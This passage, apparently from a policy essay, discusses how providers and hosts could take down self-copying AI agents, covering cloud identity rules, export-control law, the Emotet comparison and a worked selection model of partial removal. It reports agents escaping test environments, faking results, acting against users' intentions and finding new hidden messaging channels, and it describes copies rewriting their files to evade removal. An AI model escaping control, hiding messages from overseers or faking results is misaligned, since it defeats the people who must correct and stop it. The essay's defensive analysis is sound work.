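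Competition law may treat an agreement among rivals to refuse the same customer as a boycott, so the companies can share the facts but decide separately whether to suspend a customer. The warning can consist of hashes of the identity files, server and wallet addresses, fingerprints of stolen keys and the proposed time. It doesn't need to include anyone's conversations.

Sharing also matters after an incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. METR wants developers to track such cases systematically and have outside researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. These investigations take weeks, so they can improve the next takedown but can't replace a contact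 who answers the same day.

### Identity rules for cloud customers

A host can shut down a server without knowing who rents it, but a verified name gives investigators someone to ask about the other copies. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have required American companies that rent out computing power, and their foreign resellers, to verify the identity of foreign customers. They would also have had to report the use of their services to train large AI models, as Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) bases the proposal on a January 2021 executive order about foreign cyberattacks.

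The security argument for the Commerce Department's proposed know-your-customer rule was that Chinese and Russian hackers rent American servers to get a domestic network address, and the National Security Agency may not monitor American networks. Cloud companies opposed the plan, according to The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry*. Digital Policy Alert records that the consultation closed on 29 April 2024, and no final rule seems to have followed. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

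The rule would have helped only a little against self-copying agents. It covered only foreign customers, so it would not have applied to an agent that used an American owner's login. It also treated every customer as a person or organisation with a nationality, so an agent without an owner could have passed only under a borrowed or false name.

Congress has since turned to a different problem, Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips through the cloud. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reports that the Senate had not voted on its own version by the end of July. The act would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote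 access to controlled technology, but the department would still have to write detailed rules.

An agent like BobClaw needs only a cheap server without advanced chips, so rules limited to those chips would rarely affect it. They might affect an agent that rents a data-centre processor to run its own model. The Senate and House versions also differ in scope. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* notes that the Senate text covers only rented infrastructure and users tied to a few countries, including China and Russia. The House text seems to cover software services too, which could give the government power over access to American AI models.

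For now, most US hosts can decide how closely to check ordinary customers, within existing sanctions and export rules. *Personality Self-Replicators* suggests that they look for servers that make frequent calls to language model providers, then check those servers for dangerous behaviour. This requires no identity documents, but the first step would also flag the many ordinary web applications that make such calls.

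### Emotet's return

Emotet was a malicious program that spread by email and gave other criminals a way into the computers it infected. In January 2021, police from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests. They used the servers to send infected computers an update that removed Emotet in April. By November, it was spreading again, after people behind it installed a new version on computers infected with another malicious program, TrickBot.

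The takedown disrupted Emotet for nearly ten months and spared many victims, but it didn't end the threat, because some of the people who could rebuild the network were still free and TrickBot gave them a way to distribute it. Self-copying agents could return in a similar way if a helper still had their identity files or an unfrozen wallet. An agent might also need less help than Emotet did, because one surviving copy with some money could set up the next server by itself.

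A month without sightings after a takedown is therefore weak evidence that it worked. Providers and hosts should keep checking new accounts against the saved hashes, and look for copies that have moved to other services before they measure the takedown's effect. A returning agent will probably have different files that no longer match the hashes, but known wallets and command sequences may still identify it.

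### Whether partial removal is worse than none

The comparison with antibiotic resistance, mentioned earlier, applies most directly to takedowns. The copies that survive an incomplete removal may be the ones that are hardest to find, and they can then multiply without competition. The argument makes three assumptions:

- The copies vary in ways that affect whether a takedown finds them.
- New copies inherit those differences.
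- Removing the others gives the survivors room to grow.

Suppose there are 1,000 copies, and 10 of them have an edit that makes them use a host that ignores complaints. Each takedown removes 95 per cent of the ordinary copies but none of the edited copies or their descendants. Both kinds increase by half in each round of copying, and the companies repeat the takedown whenever the total is back to about 1,000.

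| Takedown | Copies before | Evasive copies among them | Copies left | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 10 | 60 | 94% |
| Second, seven rounds later | 1,020 | 170 | 210 | 79% |
| Third, four rounds later | 1,080 | 870 | 880 | 19% |

By the third attempt, the method hardly works, but this doesn't yet show that the takedowns made things worse. They raised the share of copies that were evasive without increasing the number of evasive copies. If the companies had done nothing, the ten evasive copies would also have grown to about 870 over the same eleven rounds, alongside some 86,000 ordinary ones.

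The result changes if there is only enough paid work, or enough vulnerable servers, for 1,000 copies. Without takedowns, the ten evasive copies would have stayed at about ten, because the ordinary copies were using up the resources the evasive ones needed. The takedowns freed those resources. Partial removal can therefore be worse than none when copies have used up the available work or servers, but there is no evidence that self-copying agents are close to that point.

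The argument also fails in other cases. If all the copies share the same files and wallet, there may be no evasive variant to favour. Copies that survive only because a host was slow to answer its email have no advantage to pass on. Evasion can also be expensive, because a host that ignores complaints may charge more. Copies using that host would then multiply more slowly whenever nobody was trying to remove them. The companies can also change how they remove copies, as doctors can switch to a different drug.

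Unlike a bacterium, an agent that sees other copies disappear could work out why, rewrite its own files and tell the rest. OpenAI's agents found a new way to leave messages within days of losing the old one. This makes it more important to keep the takedown secret and remove every copy at once, because removing them in stages gives the last copies time to learn from what happened to the first.

Acting early is the best reply to the selection argument. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of being evasive, a group of ten has a 90 per cent chance of containing no evasive copies, in which case one thorough takedown could end it. With 1,000 copies, that chance falls to about 1 in 23,000. *Personality Self-Replicators* similarly says that companies may be able to end a population that hasn't spread far, at least for a while, but that this could become much harder or impossible once the copies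 are evolving.

A provider that finds ten copies shouldn't delay removing them for fear of selecting for copies that are better at surviving. If it finds thousands, it has more reason to wait until partners can cut off their hosting, inference and money at the same time. But if the copies are harming people, reducing that harm now will usually matter more than a speculative effect on later copies.

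### Weak copies as a warning

*Personality Self-Replicators* suggests that clumsy early replicators might serve as a rehearsal for larger threats. A real takedown would show which hosting companies respond at night, which companies have no one to contact and which laws get in the way. It might also persuade legislators who dismiss the risk as science fiction. OpenAI similarly calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot".

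It would be a mistake to leave defences down to get such a warning. The people whose money or computers the agents took would be harmed without having agreed to the risk. The copies could also improve in the meantime, and by the time the warning was convincing, early removal might no longer be possible. Even then, the warning might not change what developers do. OpenAI had signs of trouble in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July and still restarted its tests.

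There may also be less time to learn than this view assumes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a lasting network of hijacked machines. International Business Times UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that security experts doubt this because the internet is fragmented and such a network would need a lot of resources. A much smaller network could still do serious damage.

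Companies can get most of the benefit from a drill. A provider could release a harmless agent, with a small wallet and a built-in stop date, onto servers it rents from several hosts, and tell only one person at each partner company. The other staff would have to find the copies, agree on a time and remove them. The provider would know how many copies there were, so it could count how many the search missed.
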